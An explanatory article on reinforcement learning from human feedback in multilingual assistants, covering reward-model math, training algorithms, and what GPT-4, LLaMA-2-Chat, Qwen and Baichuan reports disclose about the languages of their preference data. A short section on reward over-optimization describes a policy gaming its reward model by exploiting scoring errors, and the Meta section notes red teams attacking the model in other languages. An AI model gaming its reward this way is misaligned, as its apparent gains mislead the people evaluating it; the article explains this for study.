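# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for multilingual assistants: GPT-4, LLaMA-2-Chat, Qwen and Baichuan

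## What is RLHF, and where does language enter it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which answer to a prompt is better. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Pretraining gives the model knowledge and grammar, but a pretrained model only continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows this with Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006, the model gives the right name, then continues with text about Florida politics, the rights of plant breeders and the Gregorian calendar.

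Nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. RLHF uses these choices as its training signal. The method became widely known through ChatGPT.

People now use assistants like GPT-4, LLaMA-2-Chat, Qwen and Baichuan in many languages. But Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues observe in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* that the vast majority of research on preference training concerns high-resource languages (those with plenty of digital text and labelled data), such as English and Chinese. This leaves it unclear how much of the standard practice carries over to other languages.

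### The three stages

The template for the method is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps of its training.

The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The contractors wrote the earliest prompts themselves, because the existing model did not follow instructions and few people were sending it any.

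The next step is to train a reward model. For each of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers that the models had produced. Each ranking yields preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. Four ranked answers give six pairs, and nine give 36. OpenAI then took a language model, replaced its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained it to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher number.

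The training rule rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into the odds of winning a comparison. If r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer is σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)), where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

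−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred is σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 ≈ 0.37. If the label were reversed, the same scores would give the preferred answer a probability of only 0.31 and a loss of about 1.17, and training would raise its score and lower the other.

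The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged. Because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, the loss does not determine how scores on one prompt compare with scores on another. A reward of 1.2 for a Swahili answer therefore may not indicate the same quality as a reward of 1.2 for an English one, even when the model ranks answers perfectly within each language.

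In the third stage the reward model takes over from the contractors. The policy, meaning the assistant model under training, writes answers to a further 31,000 prompts that carry no human labels, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, and a KL penalty charges it for moving away from that model's output probabilities. Training maximizes the average, over prompts and over answers that the policy itself samples, of

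r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the policy's probability of giving answer y, and π_SFT(y | x) is the SFT model's. The average of the logarithm of their ratio is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives the penalty its name. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. In an invented example, β is 0.1 and the policy has become 148 times as likely as the SFT model to produce some answer. The natural logarithm of 148 is about 5, so the penalty is 0.5, which reduces a reward of 1.2 to 0.7. A plainer answer with a reward of 0.8 now scores higher, because it is equally likely under both models and has no penalty.

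Training computes the KL penalty only on the prompts it uses, so if those are in English, nothing directly measures how far the policy has drifted in Swahili. InstructGPT's results hint at this problem. Its dataset was over 96% English, and Ouyang and colleagues found that after the reinforcement-learning stage, performance had dropped on several public benchmarks, including French-to-English translation, despite the penalty. Mixing in updates on ordinary pretraining text greatly reduced these drops.

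Contractors nonetheless preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-size GPT-3. Those comparisons used prompts from the same mostly English source.

Developers have since added to the recipe. Lambert describes RLHF as one component of post-training, alongside SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The latter replaces the preference judgement with an automatic check of correctness, for example of the answer to a sum. The amount of data has also grown, and the openly documented Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used about a million preference pairs.

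### Online and offline training

OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for the third stage. PPO samples answers from the current policy and compares each answer's score with the reward predicted by an additional network, the value function. It then makes answers that score above the prediction more likely and those that score below it less likely. PPO also limits how much changing these probabilities can improve the training objective in any one update, to keep a single batch from changing the policy too much.

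RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) does not use the value function. It samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts from each answer's score the average score of the others. With three answers scoring 1.2, 0.4 and −0.1, the best one has a baseline of 0.15 and an advantage of 1.05. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) instead subtracts the mean of the whole group, here 0.5, and in its original form divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It keeps PPO's limit on the size of updates. Because both algorithms compare answers only with other answers to the same prompt, a reward model that scores all Swahili text a little too low harms training less than one that ranks Swahili answers wrongly.

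These three algorithms train online, on answers sampled from the current policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) in its basic form trains offline, on preference pairs collected beforehand, and needs no separate reward model. For each pair, it raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model. DPO is much simpler to run, but its feedback covers only answers already in the dataset, not the mistakes the policy currently makes. Developers can narrow that gap by sampling new pairs from the latest policy, having someone label them and running DPO again.

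In best-of-n, the system samples n answers from the policy, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The policy itself is not trained. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) use best-of-n for some of their analyses in *Reuse Your Rewards* because it keeps the difficulties of reinforcement learning from affecting a test of the reward model. The method takes n answers' worth of computation for every question, and it can never return anything better than the best answer sampled.

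What a developer needs to improve an assistant's Swahili depends on the method. PPO, RLOO and GRPO require Swahili prompts and a reward model that can score Swahili responses reliably, but they don't strictly require Swahili preference labels. DPO requires stored preference pairs in Swahili, unless training on pairs in another language also improves the assistant's Swahili.

### Reward over-optimization

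A reward model only approximates human judgement. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the models were about as accurate as such noisy labels allow.

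A reward model scores some answers higher than they deserve, and with enough optimization the policy learns to produce those answers. This is called reward over-optimization, where the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. The KL penalty is used largely to limit it. Best-of-n can fail in the same way, because a larger n raises the chance that the top-scoring answer is one the reward model has scored too high.

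The language a policy writes in can affect which reward model errors it can exploit. Wu and colleagues imagine a reward model that, because of accidents in its training data, gives higher scores to answers containing certain words of its own language. A policy writing in that language could raise its score by overusing those words, while a policy writing in another language would rarely produce them. If so, a reward model from a foreign language might sometimes be safer to train against, though this needs experiments. The usual remedy for such exploitation is to collect new preference data as the policy changes, which multiplies the cost of human labels by the number of languages.

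### One Swahili prompt through the pipeline

A parent might ask an assistant in Swahili, *Nifanye nini mtoto wangu akiwa na homa usiku?* ("What should I do if my child has a fever at night?"). How well the assistant answers depends on choices its developers made long before the parent asked.

Language first enters through the pretraining text. A model trained on little Swahili text will struggle to understand a question in Swahili, whatever happens in the later stages. *A survey of multilingual large language models* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compiles results on XNLI, a test in which a model must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing gives about 33%. GPT-4 scores 84.9% in English and 70.9% in Swahili. The largest LLaMA-2-Chat model, with 70 billion parameters, scores 32.6% in Swahili, no better than chance. Its best result in the table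 is only 45.6%, in Spanish, so the way the testers posed the questions may account for part of the weakness. The scores also come from separate studies of models that differ in almost everything, so they can't be used to isolate the effect of RLHF. They do suggest that preference training starts from very unequal language abilities.

The parent's question then has to resemble something in the training prompts. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers, who mostly wrote in English. If the 96% English share held for the reward-modelling prompts, fewer than about 1,300 of the 33,000 were in any other language, and there may well have been none in Swahili. If a developer translates English prompts, the questions are still the ones that English speakers ask.

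Suppose the Swahili question does enter the preference data. The policy samples two answers to it. One is fluent but vague, and the other gives sound advice in clumsy Swahili mixed with English words. The annotator can only choose between the answers the policy produces. If the policy writes poor Swahili, the annotator picks the less bad of two bad answers, and the preference data contains no good answer for the reward model to learn from.

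The annotator's language also matters. An annotator who reads no Swahili would have to judge machine translations, which can hide the difference between a clumsy answer and a fluent one. One who does read it may also have local knowledge, such as which medicines a family can buy at night. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and that a contractor may misjudge what the prompt's writer wanted. Such misjudgments are more likely when the two differ in language and culture.

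A reward model's ability in Swahili comes from the language model it is built on. If that base model cannot distinguish sound fever advice from nonsense in Swahili, a few hundred labels are unlikely to teach it. Size also matters. OpenAI used reward models with 6 billion parameters even for its 175-billion-parameter policy, because larger ones could be unstable in training. A reward model that much smaller may be worse at a rare language than the policy it scores.

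The last step is to measure whether the answers improved, usually by the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer. If the judge may declare ties, a model can be ahead with a win rate below 50%, for example by winning 45% of comparisons and losing 35%. Human judges who read Swahili are costly, so researchers often use a strong language model as the judge. Qin and colleagues call this practice unreliable in multilingual settings, particularly for languages the judging model handles badly. If the judge and the reward model have the same gaps in their Swahili, both could give the trained model's answers higher scores when a Swahili speaker would see no improvement.

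### Two things that can transfer

Because Swahili labels are scarce, developers hope that training a model in other languages will also improve its Swahili. This is called cross-lingual transfer, a term that covers two different things.

In the first, the reward model is trained on preference pairs in a source language, say English, and then scores answers in a target language, say Swahili, while the policy is trained on Swahili prompts. Wu and colleagues study this case. They reason that a good answer usually remains good when translated, so a reward model that scores good English answers highly should do the same for their Swahili counterparts, provided that its base model has learned both languages. They concede that this assumption is weaker where culture affects what counts as a good answer.

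In the second case, the policy itself transfers between languages. It trains on English prompts with English rewards, and people then use it in, say, Swahili, although no reward model has scored a Swahili answer. Any improvement in Swahili must come from habits that the policy learned in English and carried over, such as answering the question directly or listing steps in order. Ouyang and colleagues saw signs of this when they tested InstructGPT by hand. It sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although these were very rare in its fine-tuning data, whereas GPT-3 needed more careful prompting to do so. The observation is informal and doesn't separate the effect of the preference stage from that of SFT.

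Either kind of transfer can succeed while the other fails. A reward model might rank Swahili answers well even though a policy trained only in English gains nothing in Swahili, and a policy might improve in a language where its reward model would be useless. To test a reward model, one can compare its choices with labels from speakers of the target language, or use it to train a policy in that language and see whether the answers improve. To test a policy, one compares its answers in the target language before and after training. With DPO, policy transfer is the obvious kind to test because there is no separate reward model, although an implicit reward can be extracted from the trained policy.

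### A claim about four models

GPT-4, LLaMA-2-Chat, Qwen and Baichuan come from OpenAI and Meta in the United States and Alibaba and Baichuan in China. They make a natural group because an influential classification puts them together. *Multilingual Large Language Model* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorts multilingual models by the training stage at which developers align the languages with one another. For the RLHF stage, it lists many systems, including LLaMA2-Chat, Baichuan and Qwen, that "directly integrated multilingual RLHF data for training multilingual reward models". That sentence omits GPT-4, but the survey's taxonomy figure lists GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 beside the other three under RLHF alignment. The 2025 journal version by Qin and colleagues still omits GPT-4 from the sentence but places GPT-4's test results under the RLHF stage.

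The sentence makes a stronger claim than the figure. It states that developers trained a reward model on multilingual preference data, whereas a place in the figure could mean only that a model handles several languages and went through RLHF at some point. That would be true even if every preference pair had been in English. For GPT-4, the survey gives only a place in the figure. For the other three models, it makes the stronger claim but doesn't give the languages, the number of preference pairs or any description of the annotators.

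"Multilingual" is also a weak requirement, since the survey formally defines a model as multilingual once it handles two languages. If the same standard applies to the data, a mixture of Chinese and English pairs would make the sentence true of Qwen or Baichuan, but we would learn nothing from it about the parent writing in Swahili.

Evidence for the strong claim would be a statement in the developers' own reports of which languages the preference pairs were in, ideally with each language's share and the reward model's accuracy in each. A multilingual pretraining corpus and good scores on a multilingual benchmark would not be enough, because a model can have both without any preference labels outside English.

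## What preference data shaped GPT-4 and LLaMA-2-Chat?

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 and Meta's 2023 report on LLaMA-2-Chat both state that the training data was mostly English. Neither breaks down the preference pairs by language, so they can't be used to directly test the survey's claim about multilingual reward models. They contain a good deal of indirect evidence, though, and most of it is against the claim.

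### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that GPT-4 went through RLHF after pretraining. But OpenAI withholds the model's size, the hardware, how it built the datasets and the training method, citing competition and safety.

The system card, a document about risks that OpenAI appended to the report, gives more detail. It describes the InstructGPT method with some additions. Human trainers again supplied the demonstrations and rankings, and the reward model learned to predict the average labeler's preference. The card does not describe the average labeler, so a reader can't tell which languages the labelers spoke.

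The card's clearest statement about language is in a footnote, where OpenAI writes that most of its pretraining and alignment data is in English. It also says that it designed, built and tested its safety measures mostly in English and "with a US-centric point of view". OpenAI had some evidence that these measures carry over to other languages but had not tested this robustly. It expected mistakes, such as classifying a text as hateful when it would not be hateful in its own language or culture.

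The footnote's "majority" could mean 55% or 99%, and "alignment data" may also cover demonstrations, rankings and anything else OpenAI used after pretraining. The footnote makes it very unlikely that most of GPT-4's preference pairs were in languages other than English, but the non-English share could have been a sizeable minority or almost nothing.

For InstructGPT, whose methods the card cites, OpenAI did give a figure of over 96% English. That figure may not hold for GPT-4, because the prompts came from different sources. InstructGPT's customer prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, and Ouyang and colleagues excluded production traffic. GPT-4's safety training drew its prompts mainly from the production traffic of users who had consented, and those users may have written in a wider mix of languages.

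The InstructGPT figure is also less informative than it looks. It covers the whole dataset, and there is no separate figure for the ranked answers. Ouyang and colleagues accepted up to 200 prompts from each customer, so if the 96% share held for the reward-modelling prompts, as few as seven customers could have written all the non-English ones. They also told contractors to skip any input whose task was very unclear. A contractor who couldn't read a Turkish prompt would presumably have skipped it, in which case the share of English was even higher in the labelled data than in the prompts.

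### Rewards from rules and from GPT-4 itself

Human rankings were only part of GPT-4's reward. After ordinary RLHF, the model still sometimes gave harmful advice and sometimes refused innocent requests. OpenAI attributed this partly to instructions that left labelers unsure what to reward.

To correct this, OpenAI added rule-based reward models, which are GPT-4 prompted to act as a classifier without further training. The classifier receives the policy's answer, a human-written rubric, and sometimes the user's prompt. It uses the rubric to sort the answer into a category, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, an answer with disallowed content, or a safe answer that isn't a refusal. The policy gets extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests known to be safe.

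The rule-based rewards sometimes conflicted with the reward model trained on human rankings. OpenAI rewrote some of the conflicting training data and calculated how much weight the rule-based rewards needed to overcome the reward model's unwanted preferences.

One example rubric that OpenAI prints would not work equally well in every language. Its category for a plain refusal requires an apology that starts with "I", such as "I'm sorry", and rules out any message containing "we". The usual Swahili apology, *samahani*, is a single word with no word for "I". GPT-4 might still classify a good Swahili refusal correctly, or it might put it in the wrong category, and the policy would then miss the reward.

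GPT-4 also helped to write its own preference pairs. One problem was that the model added facts of its own when a user had asked it to rely only on a supplied text. OpenAI's remedy had several steps:

1. GPT-4 answers a prompt.
2. GPT-4 lists any invented claims in the answer.
3. If it finds some, GPT-4 rewrites the answer without them.
4. GPT-4 checks the new answer. If it finds no invented claims, the original and the rewrite become a preference pair, with the rewrite as the better answer. Otherwise the process repeats, up to five times.

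OpenAI added these pairs to the reward model's training data, so some of GPT-4's preference data involved no human comparison. In principle, the same procedure could produce pairs in any language GPT-4 reads well, but OpenAI does not describe using it for that purpose. For false claims about the world in general, OpenAI relied on people instead, collecting ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as wrong, along with additional labeled comparisons.

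More than a year after GPT-4's release, outsiders still knew little about the people who created its data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index's *OpenAI* (2024), a scorecard from Stanford University, awards a point to developers who describe these people, for example by reporting the share who are native English speakers. GPT-4 received zero for this, and also for disclosing where its data workers lived, who employed them and what instructions they had.

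### Why GPT-4's multilingual exam scores are not evidence of multilingual RLHF

GPT-4 performed well in many languages, but this does not show that OpenAI trained it on preferences in many languages. The best-known result comes from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which OpenAI translated with Microsoft's Azure Translate. In 24 of the 26 languages OpenAI considered, GPT-4 scored higher than the previous best model had scored in English. OpenAI highlights GPT-4's good performance in three low-resource languages, Latvian, Welsh and Swahili.

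In the test, each prompt contains three example questions with their answers, then a new question with four options marked A to D. Of the four letters, the one the model gives the highest probability as the next token counts as its answer. The letters and the word "Answer" stay in English throughout. Flaws in the translations could lower the scores, although some translations left proper nouns in English, which could raise them.

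A model can do well on this test without writing a sentence of Welsh. It has to understand the question and know the answer, and both abilities can come from pretraining. A model with a high score may still write Welsh answers that are stiff, evasive or far too long.

OpenAI also tested GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of its exams, which included the LSAT and many Advanced Placement (AP) papers. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Scores on individual papers changed more. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, while AP Macroeconomics fell from 83.3% to 76.7%, a difference of only two questions out of 30. OpenAI concludes that GPT-4's exam ability comes mainly from pretraining.

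These were standard English-language exams, so the comparison can't show directly that RLHF left the Welsh MMLU score unchanged. But OpenAI may have run the translated MMLU on the base model, the version before RLHF. It states that it used the base model for traditional benchmarks, and it describes the translated MMLU in the same part of the report without specifying the version. If it used the base model there too, the scores cannot reflect preference data in any language.

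RLHF clearly affected other measures. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true statements to popular misconceptions, the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and RLHF improved its score substantially. RLHF also made the model less well calibrated. On part of MMLU, the base model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, but the match was considerably worse after post-training.

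The GPT-4 Technical Report does not compare Welsh answers from before and after RLHF. Its closest test used 5,214 prompts from users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. Labelers, who did not know which model had written which answer, preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of the prompts. OpenAI does not give the languages of the prompts, and the test can't isolate the effect of RLHF because both models had been through it.

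### What OpenAI added with GPT-4o

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) covers a later model that handles text, images, audio and video. Its description of preference training is even shorter than the GPT-4 card's. OpenAI writes that it aligns the model to human preferences during post-training, but does not give the amount of preference data or its languages.

The card gives more detail on testing. OpenAI recruited outside experts to look for dangerous or unwanted behavior in GPT-4, and most of them had ties to English-speaking Western countries. For GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and represented 29 countries. This widened the search for problems, but looking for failures is a different task from supplying preference labels.

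OpenAI and outside researchers also tested the model in five African languages. One test was a translation of ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right.

| Accuracy on translated ARC-Easy (%) | English | Swahili | Hausa | Amharic | Northern Sotho | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3 | 62.1 | 26.1 | 6.1 | 26.9 | 27.3 |
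| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 83.5 | 28.8 | 27.4 | 30.0 | 31.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 86.5 | 75.4 | 71.4 | 70.0 | 65.8 |

(The card's prose attributes the Amharic scores of 6.1% and 71.4% to Hausa, which conflicts with its own table.)

GPT-4 did little better than guessing in four of the five languages. The exception was Swahili, one of the languages OpenAI had highlighted in 2023. The translated MMLU result therefore depended heavily on which languages OpenAI chose to test.

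GPT-4o improved greatly in the other four, but we can't conclude anything definite about its preference data from this, because the two models differ in both pretraining and post-training and the card does not separate the effects. Results were more mixed on a reading test that the researchers built with fluent speakers. Accuracy in Yoruba rose from 41.9% with GPT-4 to 60.5% with GPT-4o, while accuracy in Amharic rose only from 41.6% to 44.2%, a gain of two questions out of 77.

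### How Meta collected preferences for LLaMA-2-Chat

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes Meta's preference data in much more detail than OpenAI does for GPT-4. Meta's researchers began with supervised fine-tuning on 27,540 examples from paid annotators. They then checked 180 examples by hand and found that the model's answers were often as good as the annotators' own, so they moved most of the annotation effort to preferences.

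Each annotator wrote a prompt and received two answers from different versions of the model. The team also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The annotator had to choose one answer, then rate it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (an option that also covered being unsure). Touvron and colleagues preferred comparing two answers to ranking many mainly because it let them collect a wider range of prompts.

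InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from customers, some of whom wrote in languages other than English. Meta's annotators wrote the prompts themselves, so the languages in the data depended on whom Meta's vendors hired and the instructions those annotators received.

Meta's annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately. For helpfulness, they considered how well an answer met the request. For safety, they wrote prompts they thought would provoke a harmful answer, and chose the safer of the two answers. They also recorded whether each answer was safe. In 18% of the safety pairs only the chosen answer was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. Meta left out pairs in which the annotator chose an unsafe answer over a safe one.

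The team collected preference data for LLaMA-2-Chat in weekly batches. As the model improved, its answers became different from those the reward models had learned to score, and a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on unfamiliar answers. The team therefore collected new comparisons using the latest models before each new round of training.

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons. The conversations averaged 3.9 turns, compared with one in most public datasets available at the time. Meta also used about 1.5 million comparisons from seven public datasets, more than a million of them from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. These public datasets are unlikely to have added much in languages other than English. Touvron and colleagues point to a lack of public datasets outside English when discussing the model's remaining safety problems.

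### Two reward models and a margin

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because an answer can be both very helpful and dangerous, and a single model would have to balance the two. Each model trained on a mixture of data. The safety model used 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data, because the small share of helpfulness data made it more accurate on pairs where both answers were safe.

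Both reward models started as copies of the chat model so that they would contain the same information. Without that information, a reward model might give high scores to invented facts because it could not identify them as false. But the reward models also inherited the chat model's poor Swahili.

Meta used InstructGPT's loss with one change, which makes use of the annotators' ratings:

−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) − m)

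The margin m is large when the annotator found the chosen answer significantly better, and small when the two were close. In the earlier example, the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, so the loss without a margin is about 0.37. With an illustrative margin of 1, the loss becomes −log σ(−0.2) ≈ 0.80, and training pushes the two scores apart nearly twice as hard. The model already ranks the answers correctly, but the gap between their scores is too small for such a clear preference.

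Touvron and colleagues set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test the reward models. The table shows how often each model agreed with the annotator; guessing would give 50%.

| Agreement with annotators (%) | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |
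| Safety model on helpfulness pairs | 64.6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 56.2 |
| Safety model on safety pairs | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Helpfulness model on safety pairs | 89.9 | 73.2 | 63.8 | 54.5 | 62.8 |

Even after training on more than a million comparisons, the helpfulness model was barely better than chance when the annotator had almost no preference. Annotators also agree with each other less on close pairs, so there may be little for the model to predict. Touvron and colleagues argue that the clear cases matter most for improving the chat model. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 58.6% of the helpfulness pairs when the team simply asked it to choose the better answer.

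These numbers are a useful baseline for judging reward models in other languages. An accuracy as low as 63% on Swahili pairs would match what Meta achieved on its own data. Accuracy also depends on the mix of easy and hard pairs. A reward model that handled both languages equally well would still score much lower in Swahili if the Swahili test set contained mostly close pairs and the English one mostly clear pairs. Meta gives no accuracy figures by language.

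### Five rounds of training

Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of LLaMA-2-Chat. Until the fourth, it used only rejection sampling, which generates several answers to each prompt and trains the model on the best one as if a person had written it. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated these answers, and Meta trained the smaller models on the best of them too. After the fourth version, Meta added PPO, applying it to the model that rejection sampling had produced.

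In the early rounds, each version of LLaMA-2-Chat learned only from the answers of the version before it. The third version was better overall but worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems, and the team fixed this by bringing back the best answers from all earlier rounds. The testers noticed the problem because they read English poetry. A similar decline in the model's Polish or Vietnamese could have gone unnoticed, since Touvron and colleagues state that testing to date had been in English.

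For PPO, Meta combined its two reward models into a single reward. It used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or if the answer's safety score fell below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, and the threshold caught 55% of all unsafe answers.

A fixed threshold like this is risky across languages because a score of 0.15 may not mean the same in Swahili as in English. If the safety model gave all Swahili answers somewhat low scores because the language was unfamiliar, a larger share of harmless answers would fall below 0.15. PPO would then reward the policy for sounding safer when it should reward useful advice about a child's fever.

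The finished model did well in English. On about 4,000 prompts, human judges preferred the largest LLaMA-2-Chat to ChatGPT 36% of the time, preferred ChatGPT 32.5% of the time, and declared a tie 31.5% of the time. Touvron and colleagues describe the two as on par and caution that the prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks.

### The languages in Meta's data

Touvron and colleagues do publish language shares for the pretraining data. They ran an automatic language identifier over the documents and found that 89.70% were in English. Another 8.38% had no identifiable language, partly because they contained code. German made up 0.17%, French 0.16%, Swedish 0.15%, and Chinese, Spanish and Russian 0.13% each. Together, the 26 identified languages other than English made up about 1.9%.

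Swahili, Arabic and Hindi do not appear in the list, which means the identifier found each of them in less than 0.005% of documents. If documents in every language were equally long, each of these three languages would make up under 100 million of the 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. This fits LLaMA-2-Chat's chance-level score in Swahili on XNLI.

For the chat model, "Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" gives a sentence rather than a table, stating that the initial version "predominantly concentrated on English-language data". The paper reports some ability in other languages but calls it fragile and advises caution. It attributes the weakness mainly to the shortage of non-English pretraining text. More preference labels alone might therefore not have helped much, at least in the languages missing from the list.

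The paper describes two ways in which languages other than English entered the later training. One was a technique for making the model follow an instruction throughout a conversation. Meta built artificial conversations around instructions, such as to act as Napoleon, enjoy tennis or speak French. The model wrote the answers and then trained on them, much as in SFT. Some of this training was therefore probably in French and other languages, but the technique does not require French speakers to compare answers.

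The other route was safety training, which did involve preference data. Meta's guidelines for annotators list ways to trick a model into a harmful answer, including role play, misspellings and languages other than English. Annotators who used other languages when collecting safety comparisons would have produced preference pairs with non-English prompts. The number of these pairs is unknown but probably small, since Meta collected less safety data than helpfulness data. In one experiment on balancing the two types of data, Meta used about 0.9 million helpfulness samples and 0.1 million safety samples.

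Meta's red teams, more than 350 people who attacked the model to find its weaknesses, worked similarly. They included prompts in other languages because this is a well-known method of attack, but all their exercises targeted answers in English. Meta used data from these exercises for further fine-tuning and for training on feedback.

The non-English preference data that the paper describes thus came from people trying to make the model misbehave. Their prompts are very different from ordinary requests, such as a parent asking for advice in their own language. Training on this data could even do harm if a reward model learned to treat a foreign language as a sign of bad intent and to favor refusals, though this is conjecture. The kind of prompt matters as well as the language, because a dataset can contain many languages and still have no example of a helpful answer in most of them.

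The survey states that LLaMA-2-Chat used multilingual preference data to train a multilingual reward model. This may be true in the narrowest sense, because some of the model's safety comparisons probably had non-English prompts. But nothing in Meta's account suggests that annotators systematically compared answers for helpfulness in any language other than English.

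## What preference data shaped Qwen and Baichuan?

Neither *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) nor *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) gives the number of preference pairs or breaks them down by language. Both models come from Chinese companies, so their annotators presumably compared answers in both Chinese and English, which would make the survey's description true in its weakest sense. The clearest statement comes from a later Baichuan report, which names the languages its annotators could work in.

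Bai and colleagues describe Qwen's pretraining text as multilingual, with a significant portion in English and Chinese, but this does not show which prompts Alibaba selected for the preference data or whom it hired to judge the answers.

### How Alibaba trained Qwen's reward model

Alibaba trained Qwen's reward model in two phases, pretraining and then fine-tuning, as language models are trained. Preference-model pretraining used a very large set of preference pairs. Fine-tuning used higher-quality pairs, which annotators had labeled more carefully. Bai and colleagues do not describe where the pretraining pairs came from. The pretraining pairs could have been mostly English and the fine-tuning pairs mostly Chinese, or both sets could have mixed the two languages.

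For the second phase, Alibaba sorted prompts with a system of about 6,600 detailed tags. A sampling algorithm then picked a varied and sufficiently complex set of prompts. This protects against near-identical requests, but prompts covering thousands of topics could still all be in Chinese. "Qwen Technical Report" does not mention whether any of the tags recorded the language.

Qwen models of different sizes, with different sampling settings, generated the answers for Qwen's preference data. This made the answers more varied and so easier for annotators to compare. The annotators scored each answer using a standard guideline, and Alibaba turned the scores into preference pairs.

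Qwen's reward model started as a copy of the pretrained Qwen model of the same size as the policy, so it began with the same ability in each language as the policy's base model. InstructGPT, by contrast, used a reward model much smaller than its policy.

Bai and colleagues tested the reward model on two sets of their own and five public ones, before and after the second phase.

| Agreement with human labels (%) | After preference-model pretraining | After fine-tuning | Change |
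|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Helpful-base | 62.68 | 74.78 | +12.10 |
| Qwen Helpful-online | 61.62 | 69.71 | +8.09 |
| Anthropic Helpful-base | 76.52 | 73.98 | −2.54 |
| Anthropic Helpful-online | 65.43 | 64.57 | −0.86 |
| OpenAI summarization | 69.60 | 69.99 | +0.39 |
| Stanford SHP | 60.05 | 60.10 | +0.05 |
| OpenAI PRM800K | 70.59 | 70.52 | −0.07 |

The five public sets are in English. Anthropic's two sets contain conversations between crowdworkers and an assistant. OpenAI's summarization set compares summaries of Reddit posts, and SHP compares Reddit users' replies to the same post. PRM800K has labels for individual steps in solutions to math problems. The two Qwen sets, Helpful-base and Helpful-online, are proprietary, and their languages are unknown. Helpful-base contains answers from Qwen models trained without RLHF, while Helpful-online includes answers from models trained with it.

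Fine-tuning clearly improved the reward model only on Alibaba's own sets. We would expect this if the annotated pairs were mostly Chinese and taught the model little about English answers. But we might see the same pattern even if every pair had been in English, because the Qwen sets also differ from the public ones in the models that wrote the answers, the kinds of prompts and the annotation guideline. Accuracy on the Qwen sets by language would help to separate these explanations, but Bai and colleagues do not report it.

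### What PPO did for Qwen

Alibaba then trained the policy with PPO. For the first 50 steps, only the value function learned, so that it could adjust to the reward model before the policy changed. After that, the policy sampled two answers to each prompt, which gave better results in Alibaba's internal tests.

The coefficient β on the KL penalty was 0.04. In the earlier invented example, this value would cut the penalty from 0.5 to 0.2, and the answer with a reward of 1.2 would beat the plainer one with 0.8 even after the penalty. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, and Alibaba rescaled its rewards during training, so this value doesn't show that Alibaba restrained its policy less than other developers.

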